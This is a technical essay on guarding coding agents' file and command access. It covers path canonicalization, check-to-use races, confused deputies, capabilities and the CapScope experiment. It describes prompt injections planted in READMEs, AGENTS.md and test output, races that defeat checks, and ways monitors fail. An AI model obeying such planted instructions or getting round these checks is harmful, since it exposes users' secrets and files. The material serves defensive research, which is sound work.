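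The guard may matter less with newer models. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recreated an incident in which an agent had wiped uncommitted notes, then ran Claude Sonnet 5.5 through it six times, three with the guard and three without. The model saved the notes every time and never tried the destructive command. Six runs can't rule out a rare mistake, though, and keeping a pattern that never fires has almost no downside. Anthropic's documentation described a similar precaution in May 2026. Even in the mode that skips permission prompts, Claude Code still asked before deleting the user's home folder or the whole file system, as "a circuit breaker against model error".

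In its main test, *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the accuracy and speed of such checks on 549 commands, 220 of them dangerous. A set of 22 text patterns caught 17% of the dangerous commands, stopped none of the safe ones, and took about a hundredth of a millisecond per command. The paper's checker parses the command, classifies what the program does, and resolves the paths it can find. It caught 76% of the dangerous commands in about a third of a millisecond each and wrongly stopped 1.8% of the safe ones. Without the path analysis it caught 53%, so much of the improvement over the text patterns came from resolving paths.

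In a harder test, Liu and colleagues used 600 commands that a language model had written in response to harmful requests. With the fast version of the checker in place, 37% of the attacks still succeeded. The researchers present the checker as an addition to a sandbox rather than a replacement.

OpenAI uses both a sandbox and command rules on its own staff's machines. The sandbox limits where Codex can write and what it can reach on the network. The rules let common harmless commands run outside the sandbox without approval, and they block or hold back specific dangerous ones. OpenAI (2026) explains that the rules are meant to keep Codex from treating every shell command as equally safe.

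Command rules work only for instructions about a specific command. *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) examined 481 public instruction files for Claude Code and found that only about 4 to 16% of their security rules had a matching built-in control, depending on how exact the match had to be. A deny rule can enforce "never run npm publish" but not "never put customer secrets in logs", which would require the harness to recognize a secret in the output of an otherwise permitted program.

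The rules also interrupt work. Roy counted 64 refused commands in seven weeks. In 54 of them, the agent had chained several commands on one line, and the harness refused the whole line although only one command matched a rule. Only four refusals were mainly due to the rules on protected files. Another 26 came from rules on destructive commands, often when the agent tried to delete an old build folder before recompiling the program.

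## Canonicalization and the gap between check and use

The two-path test and Commey's broker both start by finding the canonical path of the file the model asked for, a step called canonicalization. This means rule authors don't have to list every spelling of a path. But the canonical path is still a name, and it may refer to a different file by the time a program opens it.

### How a program finds the canonical path

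Canonicalization has to resolve a path the way the kernel does, one component at a time. Suppose Dana's agent is working in `/home/dana/shop/src` and requests `../latest/../notes.txt`, and `/home/dana/shop/latest` is a symbolic link to `/home/dana/archive/2026`.

| Part | What the program does | Path so far |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | puts the current folder in front | `/home/dana/shop/src` |
| `..` | goes up one level | `/home/dana/shop` |
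| `latest` | finds a link and substitutes its target | `/home/dana/archive/2026` |
| `..` | goes up from where the link led | `/home/dana/archive` |
| `notes.txt` | finds an ordinary file and stops | `/home/dana/archive/notes.txt` |

A program that only edited the text would cancel `latest/..` as a step down and back up, and arrive at `/home/dana/shop/notes.txt`, which is a different file, if it exists at all. Links can also point to other links, even in a circle, so the kernel stops after following a fixed number of them (40 on Linux).

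This procedure resolves relative parts and symbolic links. On a Mac it also resolves letter case, because the standard function returns each existing part of the path as the disk stores it, so `.ENV` becomes `.env`.

Canonicalizing a path doesn't show whether the same file can also be reached through a hard link or a second mount. To detect that, a program has to compare device and inode numbers.

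Paths to files that don't exist yet cause a different problem. According to Hacettepe University's course slides on canonicalization, the standard Unix function needs everything except the last part of the path to exist. A program that wants to create a file in a new folder therefore has to resolve the existing part and add the rest as text. Commey's broker does this and refuses any `..` in the added part. The resulting path is a prediction, and it is wrong if another program puts a symbolic link where the new folder would go.

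UT Austin's slides include a short function for tools that should stay inside one folder. It joins the requested path to the folder, resolves the result, and raises an error if the result lies outside the folder or isn't a file. Otherwise it returns the resolved path. The function catches a link that leads out of the folder, but the path it returns is text, so the kernel has to resolve it again when the tool opens the file.

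### The check-to-use race

Bishop and Dilger (1996), in *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses*, studied what can go wrong between two such resolutions. In their main example, a program runs with an administrator's authority and saves data for an ordinary user. It should write to a file only if the user could do so without the program's help. The program uses the Unix call `access` to check the user's permission for a path and, if the check passes, opens the same path.

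| Step | The program | Another process | File behind the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | asks whether the user may write to the file | | the user's own file |
| 2 | | makes the name refer to a different file | a protected file |
| 3 | opens the name | | the protected file |
| 4 | writes to the open file | | the protected file |

The answer in step 1 was correct, but for a different file. The kernel allows step 3 because the program itself has permission to open the protected file.

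An attacker can exploit such a flaw only if two conditions hold. The program must use the name twice, with an interval in between, and the attacker must be able to change what the name refers to during that interval. For the second condition, Bishop and Dilger give a simple rule. Let w(x) be true if an untrusted user can change x during the interval. For a path through the folders d₁ to dₙ to a file f,

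w(d₁/…/dₙ/f) = w(d₁) or … or w(dₙ) or w(f).

One writable folder anywhere along the path is enough. A symbolic link adds all the folders on its own path to the list.

File descriptors avoid the first condition. Bishop and Dilger compare a descriptor to a direct pointer and a path to an indirect one, which reaches the file through other objects. If a program opens a path once and then uses only the descriptor, no other process can change which file it is working on, though other processes can still change the file's content.

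Bishop and Dilger test the second condition by looking at who owns each folder and who else may write in it. This test works badly for coding agents. Dana owns the shop folder and nobody else can write there, so it passes, but every program the agent starts runs as Dana and can change any entry in the folder.

### Repeating the check

A call that checks permission and opens the file in one step would remove the gap between check and use. Dean and Hu (2004), in *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, suggested an option that would make `open` itself apply the ordinary user's permissions. But that requires changing the kernel, and they wanted a repair that would work on existing systems.

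They first proved that no repair using a fixed sequence of calls is safe if three assumptions hold: programs can check permission only by path, no call both checks permission and returns a descriptor, and the attacker can win every race. Such an attacker can make the path lead to a permitted file during each check and to the forbidden file during every other call, so the program finds no inconsistency however often it compares results. Checking the open file's own settings doesn't help either, because a user's right to open a file also depends on every folder along the path.

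Dean and Hu then dropped the assumption that the attacker always wins. Their program calls `access` and `open`, repeats the pair k more times, and gives up unless every `open` returns the same file. That makes 2k + 2 calls in a row. Each `access` has to see a permitted file and each `open` the same forbidden one, so the attacker has to switch files in all 2k + 1 gaps between the calls. If each race is independent and the attacker wins it with probability p, then

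probability of a successful attack ≈ p^(2k+1).

If an attacker's chance of success is one in ten, seven extra rounds reduce it to one in 10¹⁵, while the program's running time grows only in proportion to the number of extra rounds.

Even the original single race was hard to win on a computer with one processor. Dean and Hu's attack succeeded 14 times in a million attempts on a 500 MHz machine running FreeBSD, and once in 1.5 million on a similar machine running Linux. On a workstation from the early 1990s it succeeded 1,316 times in a million. They attribute the lower rates on the newer machines to faster processors, which run many more instructions before the operating system switches to another process.

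The defense lasted about a year. Borisov, Johnson and colleagues (2005) broke it with a very high success rate in *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, a reply under the same main title. The races were not independent, and an attacker could win nearly all of them. With p = 0.99, the attacker wins all 15 races about 86% of the time, so the defense offers little protection. Borisov and colleagues also broke a stronger, randomized version and concluded that privileged Unix programs must never use `access`. Hu conceded that they had "beautifully and thoroughly demolished" the scheme, though the theory remained valid under its assumption.

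In 2008, *Portably Solving File TOCTTOU Races with Hardness Amplification*, by Tsafrir, Hertz and colleagues, made Dean and Hu's repeated checks workable again by changing their order. (TOCTTOU stands for "time of check to time of use".) Dean and Hu's program resolved the whole path in every round, which gave the attacker some control over the time between rounds. The new version splits the path into its parts and finishes all the repeated checks on one part before moving to the next. Each check then involves a single name in the current folder, which the kernel can usually look up very quickly.

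To test this, the researchers assumed an attacker who immediately knew every step the program was about to take, which no real attacker should know. The attacker won at most about 6% of the rounds. On the most vulnerable of five machines, a successful attack would take a little over a month on average if the attacker had to win seven rounds in a row, 2.5 years for eight, and 53 years for nine. For files stored on another computer, an attack on one machine would take only about ten months at nine rounds. The researchers extrapolated all these times from measured win rates and say they don't prove the method is robust.

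The same paper describes a version that does not depend on chance. A program that walks the path part by part has a descriptor for each folder it enters. It can use the descriptor to read the folder's owner and permission settings and work out whether the user may pass, without `access` or repeated rounds. Tsafrir and colleagues expected this to be tedious to write but not difficult. This version also shows that the repeated checks had been compensating for a flaw in the design of `access`, which checks a name when the program needs to check a file.

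### Names that other users can change

*Where Do You Want to Go Today?* (Chari, Halevi and Venema, 2010) examines who can change what a name leads to, rather than the race itself. It calls these users the name's manipulators. A name is safe for Dana if only Dana and the administrator own or can write in the folders the kernel visits while resolving it.

Chari and colleagues' replacement for the ordinary `open` call follows a path one part at a time. It behaves normally as long as every folder so far is safe. After the first unsafe folder, it won't follow symbolic links or `..`, or open a file with more than one hard link. They prove that if a file has a safe name for some user, the function will never open it for that user through an unsafe name.

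The proof has two cases. If the file has several hard links, the function refuses to open it after passing through an unsafe folder. If the file has only one, every route to it ends in the folder that holds that link, and that folder and all the folders above it are safe. The only ways to get from an unsafe folder into this chain are a symbolic link and `..`, and the function refuses both. An attacker gains nothing by changing links at the right moment, because the function refuses to follow them.

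The guarantee fails if someone mounts the same files in two places and only one of them is safe. Each file then has two chains of folders above it, and the function cannot detect the safe chain when it follows the unsafe one. Otherwise the method seems practical. Chari and colleagues tried it on two Linux systems and on FreeBSD and found that it could run across a whole system without breaking real software. They also discovered several weaknesses in system programs.

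The proof assumes that attacker and victim have different user accounts, which is a problem for coding agents. An agent that runs as Dana can fill Dana's folders with links, and the function will still treat those folders as safe. If Dana gave the agent its own account and write access to the project, a tool running as Dana would treat the project folder as unsafe and would not follow a link from there to Dana's login keys, which have a safe name elsewhere. The password file would remain unprotected, because it is in the project and has no safe name.

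### A monitor that reads the name before the kernel does

Another approach puts a monitor between unmodified programs and the kernel. Garfinkel's *Traps and Pitfalls* (2003) describes the mistakes made while building one such monitor, a sandboxing tool called Janus. When a program asks to open a file, a kernel module pauses the program and passes the request to Janus, which runs as an ordinary process. Janus compares the path with the user's rules, and if it approves, the kernel continues with the request.

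After the monitor allows a request, the kernel still has to resolve the path itself, and by then the path may refer to a different file. Janus therefore had the same gap as the program that calls `access`. In the terms of Saltzer and Schroeder's principle, it could intercept every request to open a file and still misidentify the object.

Janus also canonicalized paths incorrectly at first, because the same path can refer to different files depending on which process uses it. Two processes may have different root folders, and on Linux the path `/proc/self` leads each process to information about itself. When Janus resolved such a path, it could get the result for its own process instead of the monitored program's. The developers fixed this by moving canonicalization into the kernel, where it ran in the monitored program's context. Garfinkel advises going to great lengths to avoid duplicating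 the operating system's work, since the duplicate tends to miss unusual cases and the operating system changes over time.

Linux can now pass a program's request to another process. Linux man-pages' *seccomp_unotify(2)* warns that the feature is "explicitly not intended as a method implementing security policy". If the second process only approves the request and lets the kernel carry it out, the decision is "inherently race-prone". The feature is meant for a process that carries out the request itself on the program's behalf. Like a broker, that process can resolve the name once and act on what it finds.

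### Opening the file before judging it

Once a program has opened a file, the kernel can report its device, inode number, owner and link count through the descriptor, and the result no longer depends on the file's name. A file tool could enforce Dana's rule by opening the requested file, comparing its device and inode number with those of `.env`, and closing it without reading it if they matched. The tool would then refuse the hard link and the path through the mount as well as `.env` itself.

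Dana's editor replaces `.env` at every save, so the tool would have to look up the file's new inode number each time. It would still miss the old version, which remains accessible as `CHANGELOG.txt`. A check for extra hard links would miss it too, because `CHANGELOG.txt` is now the old file's only name.

Opening a file can also have side effects. A program that overwrites a file often opens it with an option that empties it immediately, so the content is already gone if the check then fails. Chari and colleagues' function opens the file without that option and empties it through the descriptor after the check passes. Opening some special files makes a program wait indefinitely, and the function can't prevent this unless the program requests a non-blocking open.

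To keep the agent inside a folder, the tool also needs to control the route to the file. On Unix, the `O_NOFOLLOW` option makes `open` fail if the last part of the path is a symbolic link, but a link earlier in the path can still redirect the program. To prevent this, the tool can open the allowed folder first, then open each further part relative to the folder it has just reached, using `O_NOFOLLOW` each time. A symbolic link in any of those parts then makes `open` fail.

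Projects often contain legitimate links, and a tool that refused them all would annoy its users. Commey's broker therefore resolves the path twice in different ways. It first follows the links and applies its rules to the resolved path. Then it walks that path without following any. The resolved path shouldn't contain links, so if the broker meets one, somebody has changed the folder since the check. Before reading, it also compares the file's inode with the one it checked. For a write, it creates a temporary file and renames it over the target, which replaces any link that has appeared there. (In Commey's trials, swapping a folder for a link worked only when both this walk and a ban on background processes were off.)

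Linux can now do such a walk in a single call. In *Securing Path Resolution*, Sarai explains that checking the path for links in advance isn't enough, because another process can replace a folder with a link while the kernel is resolving the path. Sarai's solution was `openat2`, a new call that became part of Linux in 2020 and has options that restrict every step of the resolution. With the "beneath" option, the call fails if the path would leave the starting folder at any point. Relative links that stay inside the folder still work, but links that contain an absolute path fail even if their target is inside. Other options refuse all symbolic links or forbid crossing into another mount.

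The programming language Go has had a similar feature called `os.Root` since 2025. A program opens a folder as a root and then opens files through it. Go follows links that stay inside the root and returns an error for those that lead out. `os.Root` works on Macs and Windows as well as Linux, but it doesn't stop a path from crossing a mount point.

Both tools allow access only to files below a given folder, and they enforce this at the moment of use, when an earlier check on the path's text would already be out of date. Like other folder allow lists, they don't block access through a hard link inside the folder to a file outside it. They also don't protect a single forbidden file inside the folder. An agent that may open anything beneath `/home/dana/shop` may open `.env` there, so Dana would also need to compare inodes.

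Claude Code also re-checks an approved path at the moment of use. This matters most when the user has to answer a prompt, since several minutes may pass before the tool continues. The re-check closes the gap completely only if the tool opens the file first and then confirms its location from the descriptor. If the tool confirms the path before opening the file, a much shorter gap remains. The re-check compares locations, not inodes, so a new file saved at the same path would pass. This works for a rule about a path, but less well for an approval that someone gave after looking at a particular file.

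Anthropic also documents that the edit and write tools refuse a path that is itself a symbolic link and direct the model to the link's target. Like `O_NOFOLLOW`, this restriction applies only to the last part of the path. A write can still pass through a linked folder, in which case Claude Code uses the file's real location to decide whether to ask the user.

### Races between an agent's tool calls

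A file tool checks and opens a file within one call. An agent often looks at something in one call and acts on it in another, with a delay in between while the model generates its next step. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) treats this as a separate kind of check-to-use race.

The study used tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office work with simulated banking, chat, travel and email tools. Removing the prompt injection tasks and those with fewer than two tool calls left 66. A task counted as vulnerable if one call reads something, such as a calendar, and a later call assumes it hasn't changed. By this standard, 56 of the 66 were vulnerable. The study then tested three defenses, using GPT-4o as the agent's main model.

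| Defense | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt rewriting | rewords the user's request to discourage a separate check and action | vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53 |
| State integrity monitoring | labels risky pairs of tools in advance and halts the agent when a pair comes up | detected 25% of vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's own solutions and 14% in the agent's |
| Tool fusing | runs a risky pair of tools as one operation | average gap in the chat tasks fell from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds |

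The monitor did poorly because it judged each pair from the tools' descriptions alone, without the user's request or the agent's plan. With all three defenses together, the share of runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. The 12% is hard to reconcile with the 55 vulnerable plans out of 66 that the researchers found by hand. It may count only what the monitor detected, because 14% of 55 plans is about eight, and eight of 66 is 12%. If so, the drop to 8% is weak evidence of how many vulnerable runs were left.

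The study also doesn't show how often an attack would succeed. Its labels mark where something could change between two calls, but the researchers didn't test whether an attacker could change it. Tool fusing has the clearest benefit because it removes the model's processing time from the gap. But the fused tool still performs two separate operations, and the history of `access` suggests that even a short gap between them isn't safe to rely on.

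*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a 2026 survey, lists only two studies of check-to-use races in agents. One is Lilienthal and Hong's, and the other covers ten open-source browser agents, where a web page can change between the agent's plan and its click. Neither study measures coding agents, although a coding agent shares its files with editors, build tools and sometimes other agents, any of which may change a file between two of the agent's calls.

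For edits, a harness could reduce the problem by recording a digest of each file the model reads and refusing the edit if the content no longer matches. Protecting scripts is harder. Even if the harness compares the script's digest just before the command starts, the shell then opens the script again by name, so the file could change between the check and the use, the same problem Janus has.

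## Capabilities, references that carry their own permission

The programs in the previous section had to keep checking names because they received only names. A program can avoid this if its caller passes it the open file instead. This closes the gap between check and use, but the classic argument for it comes from a loss that involved no race or alias.

### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

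In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) describes an incident from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory called SYSX. Users could name a file where the compiler would write debugging output. The compiler also wrote statistics on which language features people used to a file in SYSX called STAT, so Tymshare gave it a license to write to any file in that directory.

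The company's billing records were in SYSX too, in a file called BILL. A user learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL for writing. Because the compiler had the license, the operating system allowed it, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

Neither party's permissions were wrong on their own. The user had no right to write to BILL, and the compiler needed permission to save its statistics. The license was broader than necessary, but even if it had been limited to STAT, a user could have overwritten the statistics. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct at first, because the compiler originally had only the permissions of the user who ran it, but the license made that code unsafe even though the code had not changed.

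Hardy considers several checks the compiler could have made. It couldn't refuse every file outside the user's current directory, because people had good reasons to send output elsewhere. Its programmers couldn't have made it refuse files in SYSX, because they wrote the code before that name existed, and some users might have legitimate access there. As with deny lists, refusing BILL alone would have left other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have had to update the compiler for each new one.

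The notation from the path rules helps locate the fault. Let U be the files the user may write and L the files the license covers. The operating system let the compiler open a name n if

res(n) is in U or in L.

The compiler's two kinds of output needed two different tests:

- for debugging output, res(n) is in U
- for statistics, res(n) is in L

BILL was in L but not in U, so it passed the combined test but would have failed the test for debugging output. The compiler had separate code for each kind of output, but it had no way to specify which permission the operating system should check. Hardy calls a program in this position a confused deputy.

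Tymshare responded by adding a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities before opening a file, much like the option Dean and Hu later suggested for `open`. This would have protected the billing records. But some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and the call didn't cover permissions for things other than files. The rules for opening a file also kept growing, and at Hardy's last count they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

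### Passing the file instead of its name

A capability is an unforgeable reference that identifies an object and grants access to it. In the original model, from 1966, the system keeps a list of capabilities for each computation. Each entry points to an object and specifies what the computation may do with it, such as read or write. A program refers to the object by its position in the list, for example "write to entry 3". Any number the program supplies can select only from its own list, so guessing numbers gives it no extra access.

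Unix file descriptors work similarly. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) compares two ways to copy a file on Unix. In the first, the user gives a program two file names. The program opens the files itself, so it needs permission to open any file the user might name. In the second, the shell opens both files and starts a program that reads from one descriptor and writes to the other. This program also runs with all the user's authority, but it needs only the two descriptors to copy the file.

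Here is Hardy's case again, first with names and then with capabilities.

| Step | With names | With capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Tymshare installs the compiler | it may write any file in SYSX | it holds one capability, for writing to STAT |
| The compiler saves statistics | opens STAT by name | uses the capability it holds |
| A user asks for debugging output | passes a name | passes a capability for a file |
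| A user tries to choose BILL | passes the text "BILL" | has no capability for BILL to pass |

The compiler no longer has to determine whose permission applies, because each reference comes with the permission of whoever supplied it. On Unix, a launcher with only the user's permissions could open the output file and pass the descriptor to the compiler. If the user asked for BILL, the launcher would fail to open it. Tymshare would also have to remove the license and stop the compiler from accepting file names. Otherwise, a user could still make the compiler write to BILL by naming it as the output file.

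A program that holds separate permissions and chooses among them can still become a confused deputy. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) compares such permissions to keys. If the program receives a name and tries every key it holds until one works, it may use a key it was given for another purpose. Capabilities avoid this by combining the name and the key in a single reference.

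### Narrowing, sharing and revoking access

Anyone who holds a capability can derive a weaker one from it, but never a stronger one. This is called attenuation. If the original capability allows a set of operations R, the derived one allows a set R′ ⊆ R. For example, Dana could hold a capability to read and write her design notes, and give a formatting program one that only lets it read them.

Giving a capability to another program is called delegation. In the version of the theory that Miller and colleagues defend, programs are objects too, and one program can send a message to another only if it holds a capability for that program. To share the notes with the formatter, Dana's build tool therefore needs a capability for each. If no chain of capabilities connects two groups of programs, no program in either group can create one.

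Revocation has to be set up in advance, because nobody can remove a capability from a program that already holds it. In 1974, David Redell described a solution that uses a forwarding object. The build tool gives the formatter a capability for the forwarder, which passes each request on to the notes. The build tool keeps a second capability that can turn off the forwarding. Once it does so, the formatter's capability stops working, as do any copies the formatter has shared with other programs. The build tool still can't take back anything the formatter has already read.

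### Three objections and the replies

Some researchers have argued that capabilities are just another way to store access control lists, which record who may use each file. Both seem to come from a table like this one:

| | `.env` | `notes.txt` |
|---|---|---|
| Dana | read, write | read, write |
| Test runner | read | – |
| Formatter | – | read |

An access list stores one column of the table with the file, and a capability list stores one row with the program. Miller and colleagues argue that the table shows permissions at a single moment and leaves out how programs refer to files and how permissions change. If `.env` has an access list, the test runner still needs a separate way to refer to the file, usually a path, and the list needs a way to refer to the test runner. Programs start and stop constantly, so in practice access lists name user accounts, and the kernel therefore can't distinguish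 Dana from her agent.

Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016), in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, later proved formally that access control and capabilities differ. They defined a small programming language with two sets of rules. The access control rules check each write, while the capability rules check whether a program may obtain a reference for writing. Every program that runs under the capability rules also runs under the access control rules, but a program that stores but never uses a reference it isn't allowed to write through will run only under access control. Both sets of rules prevent unauthorized writes, but they differ in what a program can hold and pass on.

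The second objection is that capabilities can't be confined, meaning that nobody can stop them from spreading. It goes back to a 1984 argument by Earl Boebert about a system with a secret and a public level. Secret programs may read public data but must not write to it. In Boebert's example, a public program has a capability to write public data and stores that capability in a public file. A secret program reads the file, obtains the capability and can then write secrets where the public program can read them.

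Boebert assumes that a program can send a capability anywhere it can send data. In most capability systems, the kernel keeps capabilities separate from data, so it can let a secret program read public data without letting it pick up capabilities there. Miller and colleagues cite a formal proof that such systems can enforce confinement. They concede that Boebert is right about systems where a capability is just a string of bits that the system can't distinguish from other data. The replies don't cover covert channels, such as signaling through the timing of a program's actions.

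Redell's forwarder answers the third objection, that nobody can revoke a capability. But forwarding makes it harder to find out who has access. Miller and Shapiro discuss a proposal to give security officers a list of everyone who may use a compromised file. The list would leave out any program that reaches the file through a forwarder. They take this as evidence that listing direct permissions is the wrong analysis. They may be right, but security officers would still need another way to find those programs.

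Gutmann (2015), in a mailing-list post about the paper *Capability Myths Demolished* and with the same title, objects that carefully chosen examples and theoretical solutions can "demolish" almost any supposed myth, whether or not the solutions work in practice. This is a little unfair, since Miller and colleagues point to several systems that ran, including KeyKOS, which Hardy's company built. Hardy found that capability systems were usually smaller than equivalent ones with access lists, though the company had an obvious interest in the comparison. None of these systems replaced Unix or Windows, so the difficulty of adapting existing software remained a serious question.

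### Capsicum, a version for Unix

*Capsicum* (Watson, Anderson and colleagues, 2010) added capabilities to FreeBSD so that programmers could convert existing software one program at a time. Unix permissions mainly protect users from each other. *A Comparison of Unix Sandboxing Techniques* (Anderson, 2017) explains that people now often need finer control, such as the ability to share a single contact.

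A program turns on Capsicum's protection by entering capability mode. It can't leave this mode, and its child processes inherit the mode. In capability mode, a process can't use global names, such as file paths, process numbers and network addresses. It can't open `/home/dana/shop/.env` by that path even if it runs as Dana. It can still use the descriptors it already has and any that another process sends it.

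A process that holds a descriptor for a folder can open files beneath it. Capsicum refuses absolute paths and any path that contains `..`, even if the path would stay inside the folder. A looser rule would be vulnerable to a race in which cooperating processes rearrange the folders during the lookup. To keep the program from opening `.env`, Dana would have to pass it descriptors for `src` and the other parts it needs instead of one for the whole shop folder.

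Ordinary Unix descriptors also allow more than their names suggest. For example, a process with a read-only descriptor may still be able to change the file's permission settings. Capsicum therefore wraps descriptors in capabilities with about 60 separate rights, and a process can derive a new capability from an old one only with a subset of its rights. The kernel checks these rights in the one function that turns a descriptor number into an open file, which makes it harder for programmers to forget a check.

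Watson and colleagues converted four programs to find out how much work this takes.

| Program | Code added or changed | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| tcpdump, which displays network traffic | 2 lines, or about 10 with tighter rights | opens what it needs early, then processes data |
| dhclient, which obtains network settings | 2 lines | already split into two processes |
| Chromium, a web browser | about 100 lines | already handled web pages in separate processes |
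| gzip, which compresses files | 409 lines, about 16% of its original size | a single process |

Even the two-line change to tcpdump caused a fault. The program used a library that opened a settings file the first time it looked up a computer's name, and by then tcpdump had given up access to paths. The researchers solved this by sending the lookups to a separate service. The protected version of gzip at first ran faster than the original because they had forgotten to pass the chosen compression level to the new process. After they fixed this, the protection added about 2.4 milliseconds each time gzip started, which hardly matters for large files.

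Sandboxing Chromium took 22,350 lines of code on Windows and 100 with Capsicum. The comparison favors Capsicum somewhat, because its designers did the conversion themselves and started with a browser that others had already divided into processes. The designers still name the difficulty of programming this way as Capsicum's largest problem.

A coding agent makes that problem worse because it runs whatever tools a project uses. Dana would have to adapt her test runner and every library it loads, or find another program to open files for them. The harness's own file tools are much easier to convert because they are part of one program and few of its functions open files.

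### Turning a model's words into references

A language model produces only text, so it can't hold a capability itself, but the harness could keep a list of open files for it and let it refer to one as "file 3". Ordinary programs also refer to their descriptors by number, and the protection comes from a table they can't edit. The number can be plain text as long as the model can't edit the table. A secret token that grants access to whoever presents it would be much less safe in the model's context, because the model could copy it into any file or message. Boebert's objection holds for this kind of capability.

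A numbered list works until the agent needs a file that isn't on it. Say the model reads a line of code that refers to `payment.js` and asks to open that file. Some component has to resolve the name, decide whether the agent may have the file, and add it to the list. If this component uses all of Dana's authority, it is in the same position as Hardy's compiler, because the name comes from one party and the permission from another. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes the harness of a coding agent as this kind of confused deputy.

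The harness can reduce the danger by giving the component a descriptor for `src` instead of all of Dana's authority. No path the model writes would then reach outside that folder. But an agent may still use legitimate capabilities for the wrong purpose. If Dana's agent is allowed to read customer records and post replies to bug reports, a planted instruction in a report could lead it to post a customer's details, even though both capabilities are valid and every name resolves to the correct object.

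Rajani and colleagues proved a similar limit for ordinary programs. Capabilities stop many attacks in which the attacker explicitly passes the deputy a reference, but they can't stop every attack in which the attacker's input influences which of the deputy's own references it uses. A language restricted enough for capabilities to suffice would be useless for almost all practical purposes. The researchers instead track where each value came from. This is hard to apply to a language model, whose output can depend on everything in its context. Once the model had read the bug report, a strict tracker would have to treat every later tool call as influenced by it.

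Agents that delegate to other agents can also lose track of a request's limits. In an example from *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a user asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox. One message contains a request to make a payment. The agent passes this request to a second agent that handles finances, but omits the restriction that the task was read-only. The second agent has valid credentials, so the payment service accepts the request.

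One response is to attach a set of rights to the original request and let each later step use only a subset of it. *Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026) builds on this rule. If C₀ is the set of rights that came with the request, then any step that uses a right outside C₀ is invalid, even if the agent has that right for some other reason. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) limits an agent to the rights that everyone in the chain of delegation has in common:

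effective rights = A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ

Either rule would stop the payment if the original request carried only the right to read invoices, but neither helps if the request carries all the user's rights. Dana is allowed to read `.env`, so an agent that reads it because of a planted instruction stays within her rights, and the stranger who planted the instruction isn't in the chain of delegation. The definition of a confused deputy attack in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) has the same gap, because it requires the agent to have a right that the user lacks, as when an employee gets an agent to reveal everyone's salaries.

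C₀ would protect Dana's password only if it contained just the capabilities the current task needs, and someone has to work out which those are. Watson and colleagues point to file dialogs that run with the user's full authority but give the program only the file the user picks. Dana could choose a document or folder this way, and the model's text would not affect the choice. But she often wants the agent to find the relevant files itself, and then some component must decide from her written request which capabilities to grant.

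## Capability designs built for coding agents

CapScope, an extension that Bouras and colleagues built for the open-source coding agent Pi, uses a language model to work out which permissions a task needs, but shows the model only text that an attacker is unlikely to have written. Before the agent reads any file, CapScope gives the model the user's request and the project's file tree, which has names but no contents. The model proposes the files and commands the task will need. Ordinary code then checks the proposal and turns it into a fixed set of permissions. The harness stores the permissions outside the model's context, so nothing the agent reads later can add to them. An outside contributor can still choose a file's name, and the researchers didn't test instructions hidden in names.

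### CapScope's three rules

A permission in CapScope has two parts, written Cap[e, φ]. The effect e is reading files, writing files or running a command. The scope φ is a test that a path or command passes or fails. A path passes if its canonical form lies at or below a given location. A command passes if its program and first arguments match an allowed prefix. CapScope tests each part of a compound command separately.

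The first rule, **mint**, creates authority. If I is the trusted input (the request and the file tree) and P is the procedure that turns it into permissions, then the ceiling for the whole task is

D = P(I).

If the task later needs something outside D, the harness can ask the user, and the user's approval counts as minting a new capability. The model can't approve its own request.

**Derive** narrows authority. When an agent hands a subtask to another agent, it proposes a set of permissions C′ to pass on. The harness gives the sub-agent only

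Σ = { c′ in C′ : c′ ⪯ c for some c in D },

where c′ ⪯ c means that both permissions have the same effect and that everything c′ allows, c allows too. If a sub-agent delegates further, its own permissions take the place of D.

**Invoke** checks each tool call. A call with effect e and arguments a runs only if

Σ contains some Cap[e, φ] for which φ(a) is true.

Suppose Dana asks for a repair, and the main agent assigns one sub-agent to run the tests and another to edit the source. The test output contains a planted instruction to change a key in a source file. A deny list is unlikely to cover an ordinary source file, and a single policy for the whole task has to allow source edits. But under CapScope, the agent that reads the instruction has no write permission, so the harness refuses the edit.

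### The experiment with planted instructions

Bouras and colleagues tried this on five small Python projects, each with one bug. They planted an instruction in one of five places: the README, a skill file (a reusable prompt), a source comment, the test output, or AGENTS.md, a file of instructions that the harness loads automatically. The instruction asked the agent to run a project utility or write to a project file. Either action could be legitimate in another task, but here it left a marker that a normal repair would not leave. They ran each combination three times under each of four permission schemes, for a total of 300 runs, all with the model qwen3.5-flash.

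| Permission scheme | Injected action ran | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's full authority | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| Fixed deny list | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One task-specific policy for all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The deny list made almost no difference because the injected actions weren't on it. The task-specific policy removed unneeded permissions, but every agent kept the ones required for the repair.

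Under CapScope, the model still proposed the injected action in 34 runs, but the harness allowed it in only three, all with the instruction in AGENTS.md. Bouras and colleagues give two ways this can happen. A permission may be broader than its subtask requires, or the planted text may influence how the main agent describes a subtask and therefore which permissions the sub-agent gets. In both cases the action is below the task's ceiling, so the check at each call can't catch it.

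Two of CapScope's seven failed repairs failed because the initial forecast left out permission to edit the source. In two others, the agent running the tests worked out the correct fix, but the fix did not reach the agent that could write. The last three had passing tests but ran past the 15-minute limit. Refusals probably account for some of the extra time, since the model often repeated the injected request after the harness had refused it.

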